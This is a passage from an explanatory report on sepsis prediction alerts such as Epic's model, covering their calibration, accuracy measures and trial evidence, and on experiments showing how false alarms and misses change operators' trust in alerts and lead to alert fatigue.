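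Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue for investigating the cause of miscalibration before recalibrating. If one laboratory started reporting a blood test in different units, for example, its patients' scores would be wrong. Recalibration might restore the hospital's average, but it would alter everyone else's correct scores and hide the fault.

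### Why calibration decays

Calibration is specific to a population and a time. It can worsen when the patient population changes, even if the software stays the same. Sepsis occurred in 5.6% of the US intensive-care stays behind Lichtner's network and 10.3% of the Berlin stays. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's first model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

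Changes in medical practice can have the same effect, because many of the inputs record what staff did. Lichtner's network used the absence of a test as an input, and that absence may reflect a hospital's testing habits as well as its patients. If doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, the order itself is a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing everyone with a fever, an order is a much weaker sign, and a model fitted to the old records will overestimate the risk.

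Acting on the alerts can change the outcomes too. Imagine 100 patients with a correct score of 30%. Without treatment, 30 would develop sepsis, but the alerts lead to early antibiotics and only 20 do. The score now looks too high, and an evaluator who recalibrates it to 20% may push these patients below the alert threshold. The next 100 such patients would then get no alert and no early treatment, and 30 of them would develop sepsis.

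Alerts can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when staff take cultures and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's model. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Both facts make a large effect less likely.

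Running the model silently avoids both problems, since nobody can respond to a score they cannot see. In the silent evaluation at Mass General Brigham, discrimination did not drift over nearly six months, but this is little evidence of what would happen once staff started acting on the alerts. Surgeons' organisations deal with gradual change by refitting their scores. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* cites the US Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which periodically re-estimates its risk models.

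### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used a form of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of patient data into a risk. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

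Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to how Epic defined its cases. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and it set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted which cases clinicians would recognise and when. It also used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores from after clinicians had acted.

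At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model gave alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The chance of sepsis was only about 12% in stays with an alert, compared with about 7% overall and about 5% in stays without one. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It argued that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for attending physicians and nurses. That is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases.

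Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received timely antibiotics, and they are the ones an alert can help most. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and there was one for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether 38 evaluations are too many to find one such patient depends on how long each evaluation takes and how much the patient would have benefited from earlier treatment.

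Later work raised more doubts about how much version 1 added to what doctors already knew. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Kamran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for version 1. When they kept only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments where the alerts were live. In half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

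### The second version

Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each health system can refit it to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems whose thresholds appear in the previous section. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, so the two versions can be compared directly.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
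|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 performed better at every site and threshold. It was also better at flagging sepsis before clinicians acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model detected, the score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Mass General Brigham's results were less consistent. Excluding scores recorded after an order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference to the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75.

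This difference between versions matters when reading summaries of the research. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a Northwell Health meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and the side-by-side results support that objection.

The different cutoffs for 60% sensitivity show that the score did not mean the same thing at every site, even after local refitting. The PPVs at those cutoffs give a rough check of calibration. Every stay counted as an alert had reached the cutoff before any sepsis began, so if the score were the probability of sepsis later in the stay, the PPV would be at least as high as the cutoff. It was slightly lower at Michigan (13% against a cutoff of 14) and OHSU (26% against 29). The score overstated risk most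 at Emory (25% against 37) and MetroHealth (20% against 35), the two sites where it ranked patients best, as measured by AUROC.

At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at high cutoffs that few patients reached. A properly recalibrated score there could rarely exceed about 50%, however high the original score was.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no complete blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count, as those scores vary too much. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital that wants to catch more of them would need faster blood tests, since lowering the threshold doesn't help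 a patient without a usable score.

Some of the variation between sites probably comes from the kind of sepsis they treat. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Infections that start in hospital tend to be harder to predict, because the patients are already ill for other reasons. Mass General Brigham saw the same pattern within its own hospitals, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

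### Counting patients or predictions

Suppose a patient stays for four days, and the score is above the threshold at 30 checks on the first day and at 10 checks shortly before sepsis begins on the fourth. This is one hit if we count by patient. If we count by prediction, and an alert is true only when sepsis begins within eight hours, there are 10 true alerts and 30 false ones. The count by patient tells a researcher whether the system ever flagged the patient, but it leaves out the false alerts that a nurse had to deal with on the first day.

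When Tuttle and colleagues counted the same Boston-area stays by prediction instead of by patient, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV fell from 14.5% to the 4% mentioned earlier.

They argue that the count by patient is biased in the model's favour. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Nurses don't know when sepsis will begin, so they couldn't choose that eight-hour window. The window also leaves out earlier false alarms in patients who later became septic. Patients without sepsis went home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so they had fewer chances to cross the threshold.

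The more often a patient is scored, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If each score had an independent 1% probability of crossing the threshold by accident, a patient with 16 scores over four hours would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm, and a patient with 96 scores over 24 hours would have a 62% chance. The true effect is smaller because real scores from one patient resemble each other, but it can raise or lower a model's measured performance. In Berlin, Lichtner found that longer records for patients without sepsis made the model look worse. Matching the lengths of the records raised the AUROC by 0.08.

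The AUROC of 0.62 should not stand for version 2 in general. Tuttle and colleagues used the model without local refitting, whereas the refitted model at Mass General Brigham reached 0.84 for predictions over the same eight hours. Wong and colleagues, looking twelve hours ahead, found between 0.75 and 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This method compares patients who have been in hospital equally long, so the early onset of most sepsis does not raise the AUROC, which may partly explain their lower result.

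The appropriate count depends on what the alert is for. If it puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, it is still correct when sepsis develops two days later. By that standard, Wong and colleagues found that staff would evaluate between four and eight alerts for each true one. The next few hours matter if the alert calls a nurse to the bedside immediately, and for sepsis within four hours, staff would evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each true one.

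### What muting hides

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to limit alert fatigue. In Lichtner's Berlin data, muting for four hours after each alarm reduced the rate for patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 alarms per patient per hour. On a ward with 20 such patients, that is about three alarms an hour instead of eleven. The rate for patients with sepsis fell about as steeply, from 0.74 to 0.18, because muting removes repeats whether they are right or wrong. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

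When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute the drop to earlier false alarms, which are common in patients who eventually develop sepsis. Suppose a nurse examines a patient after an alert at two in the morning and finds nothing wrong. Further alerts are muted until ten. If the patient deteriorates at seven and develops sepsis at nine, no alert comes, and the nurse can infer little from its absence.

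The simulation may overstate the harm because it leaves out anything the nurse does after the first alert. A nurse who watches the patient more closely until ten might notice the change at seven. But a nurse who takes the quiet screen as a good sign would be worse off than with no system. A display that marked patients whose alerts were muted would at least let staff tell a low score from a suppressed alert.

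### Whether alerts with a low PPV help patients

An alert with a PPV of 13% can still be useful. If checking a patient takes five minutes, finding one with sepsis takes about 40 minutes, which is a good use of time if treatment then starts hours earlier. The benefit disappears if the doctor was already treating the patient. AUROC and PPV don't measure this benefit, so measuring it requires comparing patients with and without the alerts.

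Several trials have found faster treatment with automated alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For some of them, a warning flag appeared in the patient's record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. In that group, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent slightly more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). In a trial at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, though the median time fell by only four minutes.

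The evidence that alerts reduce deaths looks strongest in studies without randomization. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 22 studies, mostly observational, and found lower mortality where hospitals used alerts. Such comparisons are easily biased. In one before-and-after study of Epic's first model, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began, but the hospital identified its cases from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis find milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and greater awareness leads staff to identify another 50 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies, mortality falls from 20% to 14% even though no one was saved.

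Death rates may also have been falling before hospitals introduced screening tools. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in four groups of British hospitals. Three of the groups introduced a screening tool, and the odds of death were between 5% and 12% lower afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for earlier trends, the fall was significant in two of those three groups.

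Randomized trials avoid these problems, but most have been small. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describe an early intensive-care trial in which 9.0% of patients died with a machine-learning system and 21.3% without it. Death was a secondary outcome in that trial, and the average effect across trials is far smaller. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomized trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.18), which is compatible with a large benefit or a modest harm. Patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening.

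Their search ended before Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) published SCREEN, a much larger trial, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. The trial ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021 and included 60,055 patients. Its alert used a simple rule instead of a learned score, appearing when at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state) occurred within 12 hours.

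*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. At first the software ran on all 45 wards without showing any alerts. Every two months, alerts became visible on five more wards, where both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge each one. The researchers could compare wards with and without visible alerts in the same months, and each ward with its own earlier results.

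Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that by day 90, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% on the other wards. After adjustment for the ward and the period, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% interval, 7% to 23% lower). The two results can both be correct because wards with visible alerts were more common later in the trial, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of their patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The whole benefit therefore depends on the statistical model having removed the effect of the pandemic correctly.

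In Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a physician objected that the published trial paper stressed the relative reduction in mortality and never discussed whether the absolute effect was large enough to matter. The trial also counted only deaths before discharge, so a patient who went home and died the next week counted as a survivor.

If the adjusted estimate is right, the alerts prevented one death for every 206 patients screened. About 15% of the screened patients had an alert, so the alerts prevented one death for about every 30 patients who had one. At that rate, alerts would be well worth answering even if most of them were false.

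The trial also found possible harms. When staff could see the alerts, the adjusted odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher, the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of *Clostridioides difficile* infection were 30% higher. Antibiotics can lead to *C. difficile* infection by disturbing gut bacteria. Among patients who met the alert rule, 81% received new antibiotics when staff could see the alert and 72% when they could not.

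## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

An alert and its absence are different evidence, so in theory an operator should judge them separately. Compliance with alerts should depend on the PPV, and reliance on silence should depend on the NPV. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast, but has never missed a fire, has reason to look around before leaving the building when it sounds, but no reason to check for smoke when it is quiet.

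Researchers test this claim by adding false alarms or misses and measuring both responses. Many also give participants a second task, such as steering, because an operator who doubts that no alarm means no hazard has to keep looking away from that task to check.

### Compliance and the PPV

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the PPV of a warning while people did a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low values, the response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to the best possible under the experiment's payoffs. If most warnings are false, dropping the other task for every one of them can do more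 harm than good.

People do not always adjust well to the quality of a warning. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students made decisions in a simulated production plant with a two-state warning, which was worthless for some of them. The students partly adjusted to the warning's quality, but those with worthless warnings kept responding to them until the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students had to read anyway.

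Across many experiments, people's responses to alerts follow the PPV, and their responses to silence follow the NPV. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alert while doing a second task. When the PPV was 10 points higher, the share of alerts people obeyed without checking was about 7 points higher. When the NPV was 10 points higher, the share of silences they accepted without checking was about 9 points higher. Checking became more common than blind obedience when the PPV fell below roughly 70%, and more common than blind acceptance of silence when the NPV fell below roughly 60%. These thresholds are uncertain because only three of the studies reported how often people checked alerts, and only two reported how often they checked silences.

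### False alarms and the response to silence

The pooled figures compare each response only with its own predictive value, so they cannot show whether false alarms also make people distrust an alert's silence. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Every 30 seconds the gauge got a new safe range, and the student had to press a key if the reading left it. One group had no help, and the other three had a spoken alert. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure.

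| | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| PPV | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The false-alarm-prone alert never missed a failure, and the students knew which kind of error to expect, so they could have left the gauge alone until an alert came, like the students with the perfect alert. But in the first seconds of each trial, before any alert or failure, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alert or none. The miss-prone group, who had good reason to watch the gauge because their alert missed four failures in five, averaged 182. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant.

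Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alert responded to every correct alert and found 95% of the failures it missed. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert dismissed 7% of the correct alerts and accepted 35% of the false ones. They were the worst of the four groups at telling failures from normal readings, and worse than the students who had no alert.

The tracking result may reflect preparation rather than distrust of the alert's silence. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert heard it in 72 of the 80 trials, and nearly half of those alerts were false. They knew they would probably have to check the gauge within seconds, so it made sense to read the safe range in advance.

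In other experiments, false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance. *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was right between 55% and 100% of the time. False alarms had a large effect on compliance and a smaller one on reliance, while the reverse was true of misses. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) used a similar search for enemy targets to compare four theories of how people respond to such aids. Only a theory with more than one process of trust fitted the results.

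### An experiment with both kinds of error

Dixon and colleagues' imperfect alerts each made only one kind of error, which may have made those errors unusually obvious. A later experiment with 60 students used detectors that made both kinds. The students had to say whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. Each grid appeared for two seconds, and half of the grids contained a 3. In two of the four blocks of trials, a red or green rectangle showed a detector's verdict before the grid appeared. Each student used one of four detectors, with 15 students per detector. Two detectors had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%, and the other two had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%.

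The experimenters measured compliance and reliance by how far each signal moved the student's cutoff for reporting a 3. They calculated the cutoff as

C = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

where both rates are the student's own, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower cutoff means that the student reports a 3 more readily. Compliance is the cutoff without help minus the cutoff after red. Reliance is the cutoff after green minus the cutoff without help.

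Here is an invented student with the same eyesight throughout.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rectangle | 69% | 31% | 0 |
| After red | 84% | 50% | −0.5 |
| After green | 50% | 16% | 0.5 |

This student's compliance and reliance are both 0.5. Comparing responses to each signal with unaided performance measures the two separately, so a student who ignored green would have a reliance of zero, however strongly they responded to red.

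The students complied with red whether the NPV was 75% or 95%. Their reliance on green, however, was clear when the PPV was 95% but indistinguishable from zero when it was 75%. Green was right nine times out of ten in both groups, so the ideal response to it was the same. Preparation cannot explain this result, because the students had no second task and had to answer for every grid.

Response times suggest a milder effect. Compared with unaided trials, students answered 0.94 seconds faster after a green signal when the PPV was 95%, and 0.42 seconds faster when it was 75%. False alarms therefore weakened reliance but may not have eliminated it. With 15 students per detector, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

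All four groups of students would have done better by copying their detector's answer. The two weaker detectors separated grids containing a 3 from grids without one by 1.93 standard deviations, but students using them reached only about 1.5. After some practice, these students did about as well without the detector (1.41) as with it (1.46). The two stronger detectors had a separation of 3.03, and students using them reached 2.08 in the first aided block and 2.33 in the second. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes such under-reliance as the usual response to imperfect aids.

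### Where operators look

Eye movements show reliance more directly than steering errors do. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the gaze of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the terrain for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One imperfect alert produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm.

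| | No alert | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Time from alert to first look, when busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

As the theory predicts, misses led pilots to check the gauges more when the alert was silent, and false alarms made them slower to respond to alerts. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert also looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect alert, even though their alert caught nine in ten failures. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made these pilots suspicious of the whole system.

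Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges than those with the perfect alert, and then about seven seconds more to respond, apparently because they were checking whether the alert was real. In quiet periods, every group detected every failure. Both imperfect alerts left busy pilots worse off than having no alert, although the detection rates for busy periods come from few events, since each pilot faced only ten failures in total.

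### Why false alarms do more damage

One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who answers an alert and finds nothing wrong has seen the error, but may never learn of a miss. This probably matters in real workplaces, but it cannot fully explain the results with the digit grids, because those students saw a red or green rectangle every time and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

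Another explanation is that people fear missing a hazard more than acting needlessly, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to trust its silence. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in a simulated chemical plant. Lowering the PPV from 90% to 70% reduced blind compliance by about 25%, and lowering the NPV from 98% to only 93% reduced blind reliance by the same amount. The stronger response to the drop in NPV could reflect a special fear of misses, but people who responded only to the relative increase in errors would behave in much the same way. The share of alerts that were wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong rose to three and a half times its original level, from 2% to 7%.

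The reason for a false alarm also matters, and PPV does not measure it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator, some with a collision warning and some without. The drive included five traffic events that required action and 12 that were harmless. Two versions of the warning sounded for all five dangerous events and gave 12 needless alarms, so both had a PPV of 29%. In one version, the needless alarms came with something the driver could see, such as a car edging into the lane, while in the other they seemed random.

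Drivers braked for 82% of the needless alarms that were understandable and 35% of those that were random. The type of alarm also made a difference in four dangerous events that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch. Drivers who had received understandable alarms braked more often than any other group, including drivers with a perfectly accurate warning. Those who had received random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.8 for the understandable version, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the random one.

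Practice may account for part of this, since drivers with understandable alarms had up to 12 extra chances to brake for an alarm and a visible event together. But they also braked more for harmless events. When a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive, the type of warning made no significant difference.

### A lower threshold that helped pilots

False alarms can still be worth having if they come with fewer misses. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, student pilots did better with a lower-threshold alert than with a neutral one. They had a small traffic map in the corner of the screen and, while steering, had to click on any aircraft that would pass within three miles of their own. A different group of twelve pilots used each alert, and both alerts were correct for 75% of the aircraft.

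| | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms among 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Alert's own separation of conflicts from safe aircraft (d′) | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Pilots' separation of conflicts from safe aircraft (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Average steering error | 274 | 245 |

The better steering fits the theory, because with fewer misses pilots could rely on silence and look at the map less. The evidence that they also complied less with alerts is mixed. They responded about a second more slowly with the lower threshold when steering was easy, but overall response times did not differ significantly. When Wickens and Colcombe looked only at responses to correct alerts, pilots with the basic two-state alert seemed to comply more at the lower threshold.

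The large improvement in judging conflicts is harder to explain, because the alert itself was only slightly better at the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop on the map, which made them easier to judge, but they acknowledge that much of the gain remains unexplained. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so some of the gap could come from differences between the pilots, although they had similar flying experience.

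Wickens and Colcombe also tried a three-level alert, which added an amber warning for aircraft on course to pass three or four miles away. They expected pilots to keep steering when they saw amber and to switch attention quickly only for a clear conflict. The extra level brought no overall benefit. At the neutral threshold, average steering error was 282 with three levels and 265 with two. At the lower threshold, pilots judged conflicts less accurately with three levels than with two when steering was difficult. The amber warnings covered the hardest cases, aircraft that would just enter or just miss the three-mile zone, so pilots still had to use the map to work out whether there was a conflict.

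At the neutral threshold, spoken alerts worked much better than a coloured border, improving the pilots' judgement of conflicts from 1.37 to 2.14 without affecting steering. The lower threshold produced more spoken alerts, each of which interrupted the pilots. There, the advantage over the border almost disappeared and steering became slightly worse.

### The dispute over the threshold

Sorkin and Woods reached a different conclusion about false alarms by studying "alerted monitors", their term for operators in cockpits, factories or control rooms who work with an automatic detector. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's analysis implies that the operator and detector together outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

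The result can depend on how much time the operator has for each alert. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 cases are hazards and an operator has two hours to check all the alerts. With a minute per alert, the operator recognises 95% of the real hazards and wrongly acts on 5% of the false alarms. With only 20 seconds per alert, the operator recognises 60% of the real hazards and wrongly acts on 20% of the false alarms.

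| | High threshold | Low threshold, two hours | Low threshold, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 45 | 270 | 270 |
| Time per alert | 1 minute | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| Hazards the operator acts on | 67 | 57 | 90 |
| False alarms the operator acts on | 2 | 54 | 14 |

The detector catches 25 more hazards at the low threshold, but the hurried operator acts on ten fewer. If the operator has enough time to check each alert properly, they act on 23 more at that threshold.

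Experiments support the idea that workload affects how operators respond to alerts. In a study by Wickens and colleagues, pilots detected every failure in quiet periods, whatever kind of errors their alert made. When they were busy, they did worst with an alert that gave false alarms. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where the alarms had PPVs from 10% to 90%. When participants could not see the data behind the alarms, many of those whose alarms had a low PPV ignored them. When they could check the data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their second task became more demanding.

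Ease of checking may also explain why false alarms hurt the students in Dixon and colleagues' study but not the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's. The pilots could judge an alert by watching two aircraft on a map, whereas the students had to read an awkward gauge and work out whether its value was within a range that changed every trial. The pilots' alert also had a higher PPV, 72% compared with 56%. The number of alerts does not explain why false alarms hurt only the students, because the pilots with the lower threshold received more of them. Those pilots received 58 alerts in about 14 minutes, or four a minute, while the students with the false-alarm-prone alert received fewer than two a minute.

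Misses affect participants in these experiments partly because participants find out about them. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether their answer was correct. A nurse may never learn that a patient who moved to another ward developed sepsis after the system gave no alert. Where misses are hard to see, operators may keep trusting the absence of an alert when they should not, and their behaviour will depend mostly on the false alarms they can see. Experiments with immediate feedback therefore probably overstate how quickly misses make people more careful at work.

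Designers sometimes look for a minimum accuracy instead of a threshold. Schuler cites Wickens and Dixon's review of 20 studies, which found that people generally did better without an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time. That figure is a useful warning about poor detectors, but it doesn't help designers decide how to divide the errors between false alarms and misses. Pilots' results with Wickens and Colcombe's two alerts were very different, even though both alerts were 75% accurate.

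### How responses change with practice

Most of these experiments averaged people's behaviour over the whole session, which can hide learning. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed 41 students as they operated a simulated drone over 100 trials. The students kept a target centred while an aid reported whether four photographs contained a threat, meaning a person. They could switch screens to check the photographs, but then they could not see the tracking task. The aid was right 70% of the time when it gave an alert and 84% of the time when it did not.

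Between the first and last quarters, the share of alerts that students accepted without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences from 44% to 65%. Their tracking scores improved by almost 30%, while their scores for finding threats hardly changed. They had learned to use the aid to free their attention for tracking.

The averages resemble probability matching, in which a person obeys about 70% of alerts when 70% of them are right. Without other evidence, this strategy gives the right answer after only 58% of alerts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for obeying every time. But few of the students did this. By the last quarter, about 16 of the 41 blindly obeyed more than 90% of alerts, and almost as many blindly obeyed fewer than 10%. The second group includes students who checked nearly every alert as well as any who ignored them, so low blind compliance does not necessarily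 mean distrust.

Schuler then ran the same task with 125 people in five groups. The aid had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group, but the base rate ranged from 10% to 50%, which changed both predictive values. The table compares the first and last quarters of the session.

| PPV | NPV | Alerts obeyed unchecked | Alerts dismissed unchecked | Silences accepted unchecked |
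|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 96% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 47% → 66% |
| 33% | 92% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 42% → 62% |
| 46% | 87% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 17% → 33% |
| 57% | 82% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 45% → 61% |
| 67% | 75% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 29% → 40% |

In the first quarter of the experiment, people obeyed alerts at similar rates whether the PPV was 18% or 67%, but by the end their responses reflected the difference. Frequent false alarms did not stop people from relying on silence, since the group with the lowest PPV accepted silence most often. That group also had the highest NPV, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of NPV.

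Even after practice, participants checked more alerts than was best for their scores. A correct answer about a threat earned up to five points, but Schuler estimated that checking lowered the tracking score by about four, so checking an alert gained about one point. Without checking, obeying an alert with a PPV of 67% gained about 3.3 points on average, and dismissing one with a PPV of 18% gained about 4.1. Participants still checked between 40% and 65% of alerts in the last quarter, depending on the group. The four-point estimate may be too high, because it compares trials in which people chose to check with trials in which they did not, and weaker trackers may have checked more often. Participants may also have cared more about missing a threat than the scoring justified.

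Bad experiences seem to change behaviour faster than good ones. Schuler reviews two experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an automated aid. People sharply reduced their use of the aid when its accuracy started high and then fell, but increased their use slowly when its accuracy started low and then rose. Descriptions of an aid may matter less than experience with it. In a simulated warehouse, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people accurate or misleading statements about the reliability of an aid that was right 75% of the time. Compliance and reliance both rose over two to four days of use, and the statements had no effect on either.

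## Alert fatigue: what it is, how it is measured and what reduces it

People in hospitals, control rooms and security teams use the term "alert fatigue" for what happens when people receive many alerts and stop giving them much attention. The laboratory experiments showed that this can happen when people learn that most alerts are false. Two other mechanisms are also called alert fatigue, and the three have different remedies.

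### Three mechanisms

In the cry-wolf effect, operators learn from experience that alerts are usually false. If 19 of a nurse's last 20 alerts were false, the nurse expects the next one to be false too. The effect depends on the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value, or PPV), so it can appear even where alerts are rare.

Overload occurs when alerts arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. If ten alerts arrive in an hour and each takes ten minutes to check, the operator has 100 minutes of work and must skip or rush some of them, even if all ten are real.

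Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps repeating unchanged. A driver who passes the same road sign every day stops noticing it, even though it is accurate and the driver has time to read it.

| | Cry-wolf effect | Overload | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response falls with | the share of alerts that are false | the number of alerts per hour | the number of identical alerts before |
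| Response recovers when | operators see that more alerts are real | the pace slows or more staff arrive | the alert changes or stops for a while |
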